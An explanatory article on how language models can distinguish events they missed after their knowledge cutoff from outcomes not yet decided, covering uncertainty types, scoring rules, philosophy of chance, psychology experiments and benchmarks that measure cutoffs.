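# Knowledge cutoff versus the open future: can language models tell what they missed from what is undecided?

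## What is the difference between an event a model missed and one that has not happened?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text, such as the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. A developer trains the model on a very large body of writing that ends at some date, and people ask it questions for months or years afterwards. Some of those questions are about things the training data could not contain. A model whose data ends in January 2026 missed the final of the 2026 football World Cup, which took place that July, but the score has been published and can be looked up. As of December 2026, the 2028 US presidential election has not happened, so it has no winner yet.

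The model's training data contains neither event's result, so the model can't tell the two apart by recall alone. It also needs to know when its knowledge stops and when the user is asking, and both dates are harder to determine than they sound.

### How a model comes to have a cutoff

During training, a computer adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to make the model better at predicting the next piece of text in the training material. Facts that recur in the material affect those numbers. The numbers stay fixed after release, so conversations with users and later news do not change them.

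Developers seldom keep training a released model on new text. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons: further training can be impractical for large models, and new material can damage what a model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Each model is therefore released with a *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing.

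Language models are usually trained in two stages. The first teaches the model to predict text and produces a *base model*. The second teaches it to follow instructions and produces an *instruction-tuned model*, the kind that most people use in a chatbot. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, says it pretrains its models on large and varied datasets, then does substantial post-training to make them effective assistants. The second stage can change how a model handles questions about dates. Given the words "The winner of the 2026 World Cup was", a base model continues with a likely name, whereas an instruction-tuned model can learn to reply that it does not know.

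A cutoff is also less sharp than a single date suggests. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists two dates for each model, a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For one model, the training data cutoff is January 2026 and the reliable knowledge cutoff is August 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* lists a cutoff of March 2026, with a warning that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. A model may therefore know only part of an event close to its cutoff, or know recent events in one field and miss those in another.

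There is always a gap between a model's cutoff and the moment someone uses it, and the gap grows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026 as the cutoff of one of the company's models. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, launched the same model on its own service on 8 September 2026 and will withdraw it no sooner than 8 September 2027, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*. Customers there started using the model more than four months after the cutoff, and some may still be asking it questions sixteen months after the cutoff. The resulting mismatch between the period a model's knowledge describes and the period a question is about is called *temporal misalignment*.

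### Three dates and three cases

K is the knowledge cutoff. N is the *present date*, the real date on which a user asks the question. R is the date on which the answer goes on record and a person could look it up.

If R falls before K, the model may know the answer, though it may have missed an obscure one. If R falls after K and no later than N, the question concerns an *unseen event*, whose answer exists but came too late for the training data. If R falls after N, the question concerns an *open outcome*, which has no answer yet.

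The same question can change category as time passes. In March 2026, the result of the World Cup was an open outcome. On 19 July, it became an unseen event for every model with an earlier cutoff, including Claude Fable 5.1, whose cutoff is the end of June 2026 according to Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). A model with training data from that autumn may know who won.

R also depends on the exact wording of a question, as the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 show. The Associated Press had reported by the early hours of 4 November that Democrats had won both the Senate and the House of Representatives, in MPR News' *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress* (2026). Whether they would hold at least 258 House seats was not settled until 22 November, when a race in North Carolina brought the tally to that number, according to PBS News' *Democrats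 clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). On 10 November, control of the House was therefore an unseen event for a model with a January cutoff, while the question about 258 seats was still open, even though voters had cast the ballots for both by 3 November.

A calendar gives R in advance for elections and finals, but not for resignations, earthquakes or deaths. If a user asks whether a certain minister has resigned, a model without a search tool can establish at most that the minister was in office at K. It cannot tell a resignation it missed from one that has not happened, so it should describe the situation at K and mention how much time has passed since. Scheduled dates can slip too (the 2020 Tokyo Olympics took place in 2021), so a model should treat a date in its training data as strong but not conclusive evidence about R.

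### What follows if a model takes its cutoff for the present

A language model has no internal clock, so it has to get the current date from the text it is given or guess. Anthropic's *System Prompts* describes how the company's web and mobile apps give Claude the date in a system prompt, a block of standing instructions placed before the conversation. That prompt does not apply to the interface developers use to build Claude into their own products, so those developers have to supply the date themselves.

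Let N′ be the present date that a model assumes, meaning the date its answers fit. The simplest wrong assumption is N′ = K, which treats the cutoff as today. An unseen event has an R later than K and no later than the present. If N′ = K, no such date exists, so the middle case is empty and everything after the cutoff counts as the future.

When a user asks who won the final of 19 July 2026, a model with a January cutoff that assumes it is still January replies that the match has not taken place. That reply would have been correct in January. If the user objects that Spain won, the model can read the remark as a prediction, a false statement, or fiction, such as a game or a hypothetical, because nobody could know the result in January. To recognize that the match took place and that it missed the result, the model has to assume a present date later than K.

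A search tool does not automatically fix this. A model that places the final in the future has little reason to search for its result. If it does search, it finds articles from July 2026, which it also places in the future, so they seem as impossible as the user's remark. More articles help only if they lead the model to revise N′.

A smaller error in the guessed date misclassifies fewer events. If the model places the present in August 2026 when it is December, it classifies the World Cup final correctly but still treats the November midterms as undecided. In general, it misclassifies whatever happened between N′ and N. A guess that is too late has the opposite effect, so a model that places the present in 2029 when the 2028 election has not yet been held would treat that election as something it had missed, and might tell the user to look up the winner.

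### What follows if a model misjudges its cutoff

A model can also be wrong about its cutoff, K. If it places K too early, it may decline a question it could have answered, or warn that its information may lack newer developments when it already includes them. Without a date in its prompt, the model may also estimate the present date, N, by adding some months to K. Placing K a year too early then makes its estimate of N a year too early as well.

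Placing the cutoff too late is worse than placing it too early, because the model then treats missing information about an event as evidence that it didn't happen. Suppose a model's data ends in January 2026 but the model places its cutoff in August. On that assumption, its data should include the winner of the July World Cup, so it may produce a plausible name. A false statement presented as fact is called a *hallucination*. If a user says that Spain won, the model may object that its data would have included such a large event.

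Pęzik and colleagues point out that an instruction-tuned model may state a knowledge cutoff that is too early and still hallucinate about events long after its real cutoff.

### One model and three questions in December 2026

Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 4.7. Suppose a user asks one of these models three questions in early December 2026, ten months after the cutoff. The table shows which class each question falls into if the model has its dates right, and if it makes one of two mistakes.

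| Question and R | Both dates right | Takes N to be January 2026 | Takes K to be August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who won the World Cup final? (19 July 2026) | Unseen event | Open outcome | Something it should know |
| Who won the House in the midterms? (4 November 2026) | Unseen event | Open outcome | Unseen event |
| Who won the presidential election of 2028? (November 2028) | Open outcome | Open outcome | Open outcome |

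A model that assumes every event after its cutoff is still in the future will handle all truly open questions correctly, so its answers to those questions alone cannot show whether it has the date right.

Asked about the World Cup, a model without a search tool should reply that the final was due on 19 July and there is almost certainly a winner by now. It should add that its training data ends too early to include the result, which the user can easily look up. It could also mention which teams looked strong in January, provided it labels this as a guess about a match already over. A model with a search tool should search and give the answer. Spain beat Argentina 1-0 in extra time, with a goal from Ferran Torres in the 106th minute (PBS News, *Spain wins the World Cup by beating Argentina 1-0*, 2026).

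The same approach applies to the midterms. Without search, the model can answer that voters went to the polls on 3 November and that the results are very probably out, but that its training data does not include them. With search, it can report that Democrats won both chambers. If the user wants an exact number of seats, the model should check the date of the article it relies on, because the count went on for weeks.

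Without search, a model asked about the 2028 election should say that it has not taken place and that nobody knows who will win. Election day is 7 November 2028, according to How I Vote's voter guide *2028 Field Updates* (2026). A search changes the answer much less here than it does for the final. It can return an article such as Lee's *Who Are the Top Republican Presidential Contenders for 2028 After the Midterms?* (2026), which names JD Vance, Marco Rubio and Ron DeSantis as the leading Republicans in most recent polls. That is useful for a forecast, and the model should present it as such. The reply "I don't have that information, please check a news site" is good advice about the final, but for 2028 it wrongly implies that the news site has the answer.

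Anthropic rightly instructs Claude Opus 4.7 to answer as a well-informed person from January 2026 would if they were talking to someone from the current date. When the model cannot search, Anthropic wants it neither to agree with nor to deny claims about events after January 2026. Such a person, told it was December, would know that a July final was over.

A developer can also use the prompt to tell a model about an event it missed. On his weblog, Willison (2026) quotes a notice written for a Claude model. The notice says that Anthropic suspended access to two models on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July, and that Claude knows of this "only from this notice". The model can now report the event, although its parameters have not changed. No notice could let it report the winner in 2028, because the winner has not been decided.

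### Kinds of uncertainty and ways to score it

*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from missing information, and finding the information removes it. In December 2026, a model's uncertainty about that year's World Cup final is of this kind. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from chance, and no information available now would remove it; the next toss of a fair coin is the usual example. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, discusses both among the sources of uncertainty in AI models. An open outcome usually involves some of each. A model with a January cutoff has not seen the December polls for the 2028 election, and reading them would improve its forecast but leave the result uncertain. It is disputed whether the two kinds are fundamentally distinct.

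A model can assign a probability to either kind of event. These probabilities are well *calibrated* if they match how often the statements turn out to be true, so about 70% of the statements given a 70% probability are correct. Calibration alone doesn't show that a model knows much. Someone who knows nothing about football can be perfectly calibrated by giving each team a 50% chance in every cup final.

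The *Brier score* also rewards knowledge. For each question, take the stated probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the thing happened, 0 if it did not), and square the difference; the score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 90% costs 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while always saying 50% scores 0.25. If an event has a real chance q of happening and a forecaster states p, the expected score is

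(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Good judgement can bring the first term to zero. The second term remains as long as the outcome is open, and it is 0.25 for an even chance. For an event the model missed, the second term is zero because q is already 0 or 1, and anyone who looks up the result can get a perfect score of zero.

*Abstention* means declining to answer, with or without a reason. In one of its tests of factual knowledge, Anthropic marks each reply as right, wrong or declined, because it holds that an honest model should admit ignorance instead of guessing. A model that declines to name the winner of the 2026 final would get the same mark as one that declines to name the 2028 winner, whatever reasons they give. Similarly, a 20% chance for Spain gets the same Brier score whether the model treated the final as upcoming or as one it had missed.

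## If the probability is the same, does the kind of uncertainty matter?

Suppose a referee tossed a fair coin yesterday, wrote the result in a notebook, and will toss the coin again tomorrow. For a model whose training data ended last month, the first toss is an unseen event and the second is an open outcome. A forecaster who has not read the notebook should still give heads a 50% probability on both tosses.

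### Two hundred coin tosses

Suppose the forecaster gives a 50% chance of heads for each of 100 past tosses and 100 future ones. A calibration curve plots stated probabilities against how often the events happened. Each set produces a single point on its curve, at 50% stated and about 50% observed, because about half the tosses in each set will be heads. Without labels, nobody could tell from the two curves which coins had already landed.

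The Brier score doesn't distinguish the two sets either, because it is 0.25 for both. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard way of breaking the score into three parts. The first measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, the second measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and the third depends only on how often the event happens. If exactly 50 of each hundred tosses are heads, the parts are 0, 0 and 0.25 for both sets.

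The two sets differ once the forecaster may look things up. The notebook brings the Brier score for the past tosses down to zero but leaves the score for the future ones at 0.25. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, use a measure that captures this difference, the expected information gain:

gain = H(before) − average H(after).

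H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a known result. Reading the notebook provides 1 − 0 = 1 bit of information about yesterday's toss and 1 − 1 = 0 bits about tomorrow's.

### When is a search worth its cost?

Suppose a correct guess pays 100, a wrong guess pays nothing, and a search costs 5. The table shows the average payoff for each toss.

| | Yesterday's toss | Tomorrow's toss |
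|---|---|---|
| Guess without searching | 50 | 50 |
| Search, then guess | 100 − 5 = 95 | 50 − 5 = 45 |
| Gain from searching | +45 | −5 |

A forecaster who knows only that the probability is 50% can't work out whether to search. The missing number is s, the chance that a search will find the result. If p is the probability of the best guess, searching changes the average payoff by

100 × s × (1 − p) − 5.

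The chance s that a search finds the result is 1 for yesterday's toss and 0 for tomorrow's. The probability still matters, because a forecaster who is already 97% sure of a past result would lose 2 on average by searching. If the referee may have lost the notebook, searching for the result of yesterday's toss is worthwhile as long as s is above 10%.

The same threshold applies to a model that is unsure of today's date and so doesn't know whether the toss has happened. It should search if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the result is on record, because not searching forgoes 45 if the toss has happened, while searching wastes only 5 if it hasn't. If a search cost 45 instead, it would gain only 5 for a past toss and lose 45 for a future one.

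For tomorrow's coin, the useful option is to wait. If the rules let the forecaster guess after the toss for a fee of 5, waiting gains the forecaster 45, the same as searching for the result of yesterday's toss.

Lin and colleagues make a similar point about AI agents, which are language models that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. An agent that lacks a fact should search for it or pass the question to someone else, while an agent given an ambiguous request should ask a clarifying question. The agent can't choose the right response from a single number that combines all the uncertainty.

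### What is the probability of something that has already happened?

In Dawson (2009), *Does probability apply here?*, a reader of the website Math Central accepted that a die about to be rolled has a 1/6 probability of showing a six. People still say 1/6 after the die has landed under a cupped hand, but the reader asked whether the probability shouldn't now be either 1 or 0.

*A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), by the philosopher David Lewis, offers a way to accept both answers. Lewis distinguished *credence*, a person's degree of belief, from *chance*, which belongs to the world and changes over time. In one of his examples, someone enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. The chance of reaching the centre by noon may be 42% at the start and fall to 26% after some unlucky turns. Once the person reaches the centre, it is 100% from then on. In general,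 anything in the past has a chance of 0 or 1, so the reader was right about the chance of a six, and the people who said 1/6 were right about credence.

Lewis connected chance and credence with a rule he called the Principal Principle. If someone knows that an event's chance at a certain time is x, and has no information about the outcome beyond what bears on that chance, their credence in the event should be x. Just before yesterday's toss, the chance of heads was 50%. The forecaster has learned nothing about the result since, so 50% is still the reasonable credence, even though the chance is now 0 or 1. The notebook contains the kind of information the rule excludes, so reading it overrides the 50%, but no such notebook exists for tomorrow's toss.

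The question about yesterday has a true answer, but philosophers have disagreed since Aristotle about whether the question about tomorrow has one yet. In *On Interpretation*, Aristotle considers one person who says there will be a sea battle tomorrow and another who denies it. If one of them is already right, the outcome seems fixed, and deliberating about it seems pointless. On the traditional reading, Aristotle concluded that neither statement is true yet, although it is true that the battle will either happen or not. In 1920 the logician Jan Łukasiewicz developed a logic with a third truth value for such statements. Opponents reply that truth does not imply inevitability. "The coin will land heads" may be true today because of what happens tomorrow, even if nothing today forces it to happen. This fits Lewis's account, in which a statement can be true while its chance is still 50%.

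The forecaster does not have to settle this dispute. Even if the statement about tomorrow's toss is already true, no one can look it up today, so a search still loses 5. Likewise, if determinism holds, and the laws of nature and the present state of the world already fix tomorrow's result, its chance on Lewis's account is already 0 or 1 today, but the forecaster still cannot find out which. The decision to search depends on whether the information is available, and time matters because results usually become available once events have happened.

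### Do people treat the two cases alike?

Psychologists have run experiments close to the two-coin comparison. Rothbart and Snyder (1970) asked people to roll a die and bet on the result. Some bet before the roll, others after it but before seeing the number. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, report that those who guessed before the roll were more confident and bet significantly more money. Rothbart and Snyder attributed this to magical thinking, the feeling that one can still influence a die before it is rolled.

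Heath and Tversky found the same preference in a case where it is hard to imagine participants influencing the outcome. They asked 184 people to choose between guessing whether a randomly selected share would rise or fall tomorrow and guessing whether it had risen or fallen yesterday. A correct guess paid $5, but only to a randomly selected tenth of participants. Tomorrow's price was the choice of 67%. The rules forbade checking the newspaper, so the chance to look up the answer cannot explain the result.

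Under their *competence hypothesis*, people prefer to bet where they feel knowledgeable, and they judge how knowledgeable they are by comparing what they know with what can be known. Not knowing yesterday's price feels like ignorance, and a wrong guess invites blame, because that price is available to others, whereas nobody knows tomorrow's.

In another of their experiments, 55 students answered 30 general-knowledge questions and stated how confident they were in each answer. They then chose between betting on their answer and entering a lottery whose chance of winning matched their stated confidence. They tended to choose the lottery when their confidence was below about 65% and their own answer when it was above. But the two bets were equal only if the students' confidence was accurate, and those who played for money were 60% confident on average and got 47% of the answers right.

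Later experiments cast doubt on the preference for guessing beforehand. In *Guessing imagined and live chance events* (Robinson, Pendle and colleagues, 2009), two groups of adults, 71 and 28 people, preferred to guess before the throw when they only imagined throwing a die. With a real die, children, 15-year-olds and a group of 17 adults preferred to guess after the throw. The researchers suggest that people may be poor at imagining how such a guess would feel.

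Who determines the outcome matters too. In *Agency Affects Adults’, But Not Children’s, Guessing Preferences*, Harris, Rowley and colleagues (2011) asked participants to guess the colour of a circle drawn out of sight with one of five pens that looked identical but wrote in different colours. When adults picked the pen and drew the circle themselves, 79 of 124 preferred to guess before picking. When the experimenter did both, adults showed no significant preference (p = .22), although the abstract describes one for guessing afterwards. The researchers think people feel more open to blame for a wrong guess about an outcome they caused themselves. This makes the competence hypothesis harder to apply to chance events in general.

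Young children can even act as if they know a result just because it exists. In an earlier experiment that Harris and colleagues describe, children had to catch an object that would come through one of two equally likely doors. They could protect it by placing a mat under each door. Before a draw decided which door it would be, 87% put out both mats. Once the object was hidden behind one of the doors, only 43% of the 5- and 6-year-olds did so, although both mats were just as necessary.

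Adults also state more extreme probabilities about matters they regard as knowable. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, asked 150 basketball fans for the probabilities of results in 28 upcoming games. The fans then rated, from 1 to 7, how knowable or random the results of some of those games were. For every additional point towards "knowable", their probabilities were 3.7 percentage points further from 50%. Forecasts of 0% or 100% made up 16% of the quarter of responses with the highest ratings and none of the quarter with the lowest.

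The pattern held across subjects. In a second study, 205 people answered questions from a pool of 12 on topics such as the sizes of oceans, house prices and football. The more knowable a topic seemed, the more extreme the answers were, with a correlation of 0.91 across topics. An easy question also invites an extreme answer, so the researchers asked participants to rate the strength of each alternative, for example of two teams. They then estimated a number k, which describes how strongly people respond to a difference in strength:

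odds of A against B = (strength of A / strength of B)^k.

If A is twice as strong as B, k = 1 gives A odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% probability, and k = 2 gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. The more knowable topics had higher values of k (correlation 0.88), so easier questions do not fully explain the result.

The third study used only questions about the past. Tannenbaum and colleagues asked 199 people which of two US cities had been warmer, either on average over the previous year or on an arbitrarily selected day of that year. Participants rated the single day as more random, and their probabilities for it were 4.8 points closer to 50%. The estimated k was 2.17 for the yearly average and 1.53 for the single day. For a city rated twice as warm as another, these values imply probabilities of about 82% and 74%. People therefore see randomness in past events too, and their judgments do not depend only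 on a question's date.

The evidence that the perception itself causes the extreme answers is weaker. In a fourth study, 100 students first predicted a series of letters. The researchers told half to look for a pattern and told the other half that the order was random. The pattern group then gave probabilities about the weather that were 2.9 points more extreme than the other group's. But the two groups' ratings of how knowable the weather was did not differ significantly (p = .22), so something else about the task may have produced the effect.

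More extreme probabilities usually separated likely from unlikely events better but were less well calibrated. Brier scores were slightly worse for events that people saw as more knowable, but the difference was never statistically reliable. If an answer already exists, a model has a reason to look for it, but not to be more confident before finding it.

### Do the objections defeat the distinction?

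Whether a coin toss is a matter of chance depends on what one can measure. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, so the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one analysis and epistemic in another. They therefore define epistemic uncertainty as whatever the available experiments could reduce. A fast camera might help predict a coin already in the air, and if it did, buying one would change some of the uncertainty from aleatoric to epistemic. The distinction then depends on the available tools, but it still separates a toss that hasn't happened, which no camera can film yet, from yesterday's toss, whose result is already in the notebook.

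According to *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) go further and hold that whether an uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic is ultimately the modeller's choice. On this view, the labels communicate which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce. An engineer may well treat variation in soil as random because testing every site would cost too much. Similarly, our forecaster can ignore the notebook and call both tosses random, but a record of yesterday's toss still exists. Ignoring it gives up a gain of 45 on that toss and nothing on tomorrow's.

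Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty breaks down for chatbots, which can ask questions and search during a conversation. At any moment, a chatbot cannot reduce some of its uncertainty with the information it has collected so far, which suggests that this uncertainty is aleatoric. But the next question or search might reduce it, which suggests that it is epistemic. Following Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, one could call it epistemic while the chatbot is asking questions and aleatoric once it stops, but the label would change back if the chatbot asked another question.

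This is a problem for anyone who wants to label an uncertainty permanently. A chatbot without a search tool cannot reduce its uncertainty about yesterday's toss, but its user can, by reading the notebook, so anyone applying the label has to state whose information counts. Tomorrow's toss is different, because neither the chatbot nor the user has anything to consult, however long they talk. The argument also works best for questions that a user has left unclear. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of someone who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. A follow-up question can establish which country the user means, but it can't reveal how a coin will land.

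Their objection to measuring the two kinds separately is harder to answer. A learner might be certain that the probability of some event is either 0 or 1 but have no idea which, as the forecaster is with yesterday's coin. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining possibilities disagree would put this learner's at its maximum, while those who measure it by how many possibilities remain would put it close to zero, because there are only two.

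The first definition belongs to a common formula:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each possibility + disagreement between possibilities.

In bits, this gives 1 = 0 + 1 for yesterday's toss and 1 = 1 + 0 for tomorrow's, as it should. But the forecaster had to know which coin had already been tossed before applying the formula. Lin and colleagues point out that a released language model is one fixed set of parameters, so there are no alternative models to disagree with it. The formula then assigns all the model's uncertainty to chance, even where the model lacks knowledge, and would treat yesterday's coin like tomorrow's. Researchers can approximate the missing alternatives, for example with several variants of a model, but separating the two kinds of uncertainty remains difficult. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests on other machine-learning systems in which estimates of the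 two kinds had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

These findings are a good reason to distrust a program that prints two uncertainty figures and labels one of them "chance". They do not show that the referee's notebook is useless, because a model can often classify a question from dates without first dividing up its uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves want to keep the two terms, provided researchers define them and say what they will use them for.

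The kind of uncertainty can also change with time. Zhang, Yue and He (2026), in *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation*, note that uncertainty about a possible future event can become a lack of knowledge once the event has occurred, as it did for the World Cup final. They add that people may record past events poorly. If nobody wrote down or remembers yesterday's toss, its chance is still 0 or 1, but a search loses 5, just as it does for tomorrow's toss. Conversely, a search can find the date of a solar eclipse next year, because astronomers have already published it. When deciding whether to search, it is therefore better to ask whether a reliable answer is already on record than whether the event has happened.

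Many questions combine the two kinds of uncertainty. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) use the example of President Obama's decision to order the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. Bin Laden either was or was not there, so the uncertainty about that was mainly missing knowledge. The raid's success depended partly on his being there and partly on chance.

A bet that yesterday's and tomorrow's coins both show heads has the same structure. Before anyone opens the notebook, the probability is 25%, and the expected Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the notebook records tails, the probability and the expected score both drop to zero. If it records heads, the probability rises to 50% and the expected score to 0.25. The two results are equally likely, so reading the notebook lowers the expected score to 0.125 on average, and nobody can lower it further until tomorrow's coin lands.

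## Do models know where their own knowledge ends?

A model without a search tool cannot look up whether an event has been decided, but it can still check whether the event falls before or after its knowledge cutoff. To do that, it has to know where the cutoff is, which is harder than remembering a date because a model's knowledge usually fades over several months and ends earlier in some subjects than in others. Models also often give the wrong date when asked for their cutoff, and many deny knowing facts that they can pick out correctly from a list.

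### Why a cutoff is not a sharp line

People keep writing about an event long after it happens. Match reports of a World Cup final appear the same night, interviews and encyclopedia articles follow, and players publish memoirs years later. A model whose data ends a month after the final gets only the earliest of these. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models are less accurate on dated events that happened closer to their cutoff, probably because training data contains less text about recent events.

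The decline in accuracy can take most of a year. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 multiple-choice questions about the Chinese and US economies for each month up to September 2026. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy started to fall on questions about October 2025 and levelled off on those about June 2026. The decline ended in March 2026 for questions about the movements of whole markets, in June for industries, and in August or later for economic policy.

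New training data also contains old text. Developers take much of their training material from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A collection it released in 2023 still contains many pages from earlier years, including old Wikipedia articles copied onto other websites. The programs developers use to remove duplicates miss many copies that differ only in a few spaces or citation numbers.

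A model that has learned of a change may still answer with the older fact, possibly because older text is so abundant. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark built on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, warns that most models that know about the reform would look outdated if asked a plainly worded question, but up to date if the question named the reform. The wording of a test can therefore shift the cutoff it finds.

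Finally, developers can add newer material in later stages of training. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 as the cutoff of GPT-6 Astra, but Li and colleagues point out that, according to the company's summary of the training data, some of it was collected as late as 6 August.

### Finding a cutoff from old versions of Wikipedia

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) showed how to estimate a model's cutoff without seeing its training data. The method uses *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives every next word in the text a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Perplexity is lower for text that resembles what the model has trained on.

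They downloaded monthly versions of 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. For each version, they measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). They discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of each month's values, averaged the rest, and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. The month with the lowest average is the model's *effective cutoff* for Wikipedia, because the model predicts that month's versions best.

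Three models trained on a collection called the Pile had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia articles from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy that the Pile includes three times. RedPajama, a model with newer data, had its lowest perplexity on articles from mid-2019, even though its training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched that data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023.

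A version of one Pile model trained without the repeated copies had an earlier effective cutoff and no sharp low point, because older copies from the web then carried more weight.

The method finds the version of Wikipedia that a model matches best, which may be years older than the newest fact the model has learned. It also needs the probability of every word, which many companies do not provide. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) repeated the measurement on five more models, and the verb tense a model tends to use for a given year is another clue to its cutoff.

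### Dating the boundary with news questions

Pęzik and colleagues estimate cutoffs from a model's answers alone. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions, and kept the 1,713 that people could not have answered before the news appeared, or about seven per week. For example, a question about the date of the actor Adan Canto's death qualified, but one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 did not.

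Each model had to answer briefly or write that it did not know. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators. The researchers then sorted the scores by event date and ran an algorithm to find sudden changes in the average. It splits the sequence into segments so that the scores within each are as similar as possible, with a penalty for every extra split. A date when the average drops is a possible cutoff.

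Grok-4 averaged 1.67 on events up to November 2024. Its score then fell in two steps, and its refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77%. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Its refusal rates in those three periods were 29%, 47% and 95%. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs may correspond to stages of training, for example a first stage with data up to early 2023 and a later one with a smaller amount of newer text.

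A reason to doubt this explanation is that at least eleven of the models, from nine developers, show a drop between 19 and 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage with data from the same week. The questions may have become harder at that point, or web data that the companies share may have changed.

The table gives the developer's date, the date each model named when the researchers asked for its cutoff, and the drops they measured.

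| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
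| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Ministral 8B (Mistral) | None given | October 2023 | January 2023 |

Several models give a cutoff that is too early, by two years for gpt-oss-120b, while Ministral 8B gives one that is nine months too late. A model can't inspect its training data, so it has to take the date from text it learned, which may describe another model. The date gpt-oss-120b gives, September 2021, is the cutoff OpenAI stated for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model.

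Refusal rates after the last drop ranged from 13% for the small Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A low rate is worrying because the answers are mostly wrong. For example, gpt-oss-120b refused only 32% of questions about events after its boundary and averaged 0.19 out of 2. A high rate is safer but harder to interpret, because an instruction-tuned model may refuse all questions about events after its declared cutoff, even if it trained on later text.

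### How far can a measured cutoff be trusted?

Li and colleagues checked whether harder questions could explain the drops in accuracy on their own test. They gave the same questions to four older models, released before the events asked about, which scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. From the first four months of the comparison to the last four, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell by 50 percentage points, while the older models' fell by 4. Missing knowledge therefore explains most of Astra's decline.

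In the same test, the measured boundaries of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 fell in the month their developers state. GPT-6 Astra's boundary came two months after the date OpenAI states, and GPT-5.6 Sol's came four months after. By contrast, *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested other models and found boundaries earlier than the developer's date, by up to eight months, for five of the seven models with an official date.

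Both tests included Claude Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic gives its reliable cutoff as February 2025. Li and colleagues also measured February 2025, while Jia measured October 2024 with a different method. Jia takes the last month for which a model, given only a date, reports an outcome in more than a tenth of its attempts. Li and colleagues use questions with four answer options and take the month in which the decline ends. When they repeated their analysis on random resamples of the questions, the central 90% of the resulting dates ran from July 2024 to April 2025. A gap of a few months between a stated and a measured cutoff can therefore come from the method alone.

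### What models know and what they say they know

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's knowledge and its claims about that knowledge on the same facts. Its benchmark contains 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026: 1,353 monthly economic figures, 540 share prices and 333 outcomes of Federal Reserve interest-rate policy. The benchmark uses the values published at the time instead of later revisions.

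For each fact they gave the model four separate prompts:

- A plain question, such as what US inflation was in June 2023, with four possible values (or three outcomes for an interest-rate decision).
- A request to recall the value. Each value appears twice, once with a statement that the model knows it and once with an admission that it is guessing.
- A request to predict the value, with the same pairs reworded as already knowing the outcome or predicting an unknown one.
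- The same request to predict, preceded by an instruction to assume that today is the last day of the month before and to answer accordingly.

A model can get many such questions right without remembering anything, because unemployment or a mortgage rate often barely changes from one month to the next. Qian and colleagues therefore left out the 47% of numerical facts for which repeating the previous month's value gives the right answer. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, so the researchers gave rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight in the score. They measured knowledge on the remaining 1,340 facts, on which guessing gets about 27% right.

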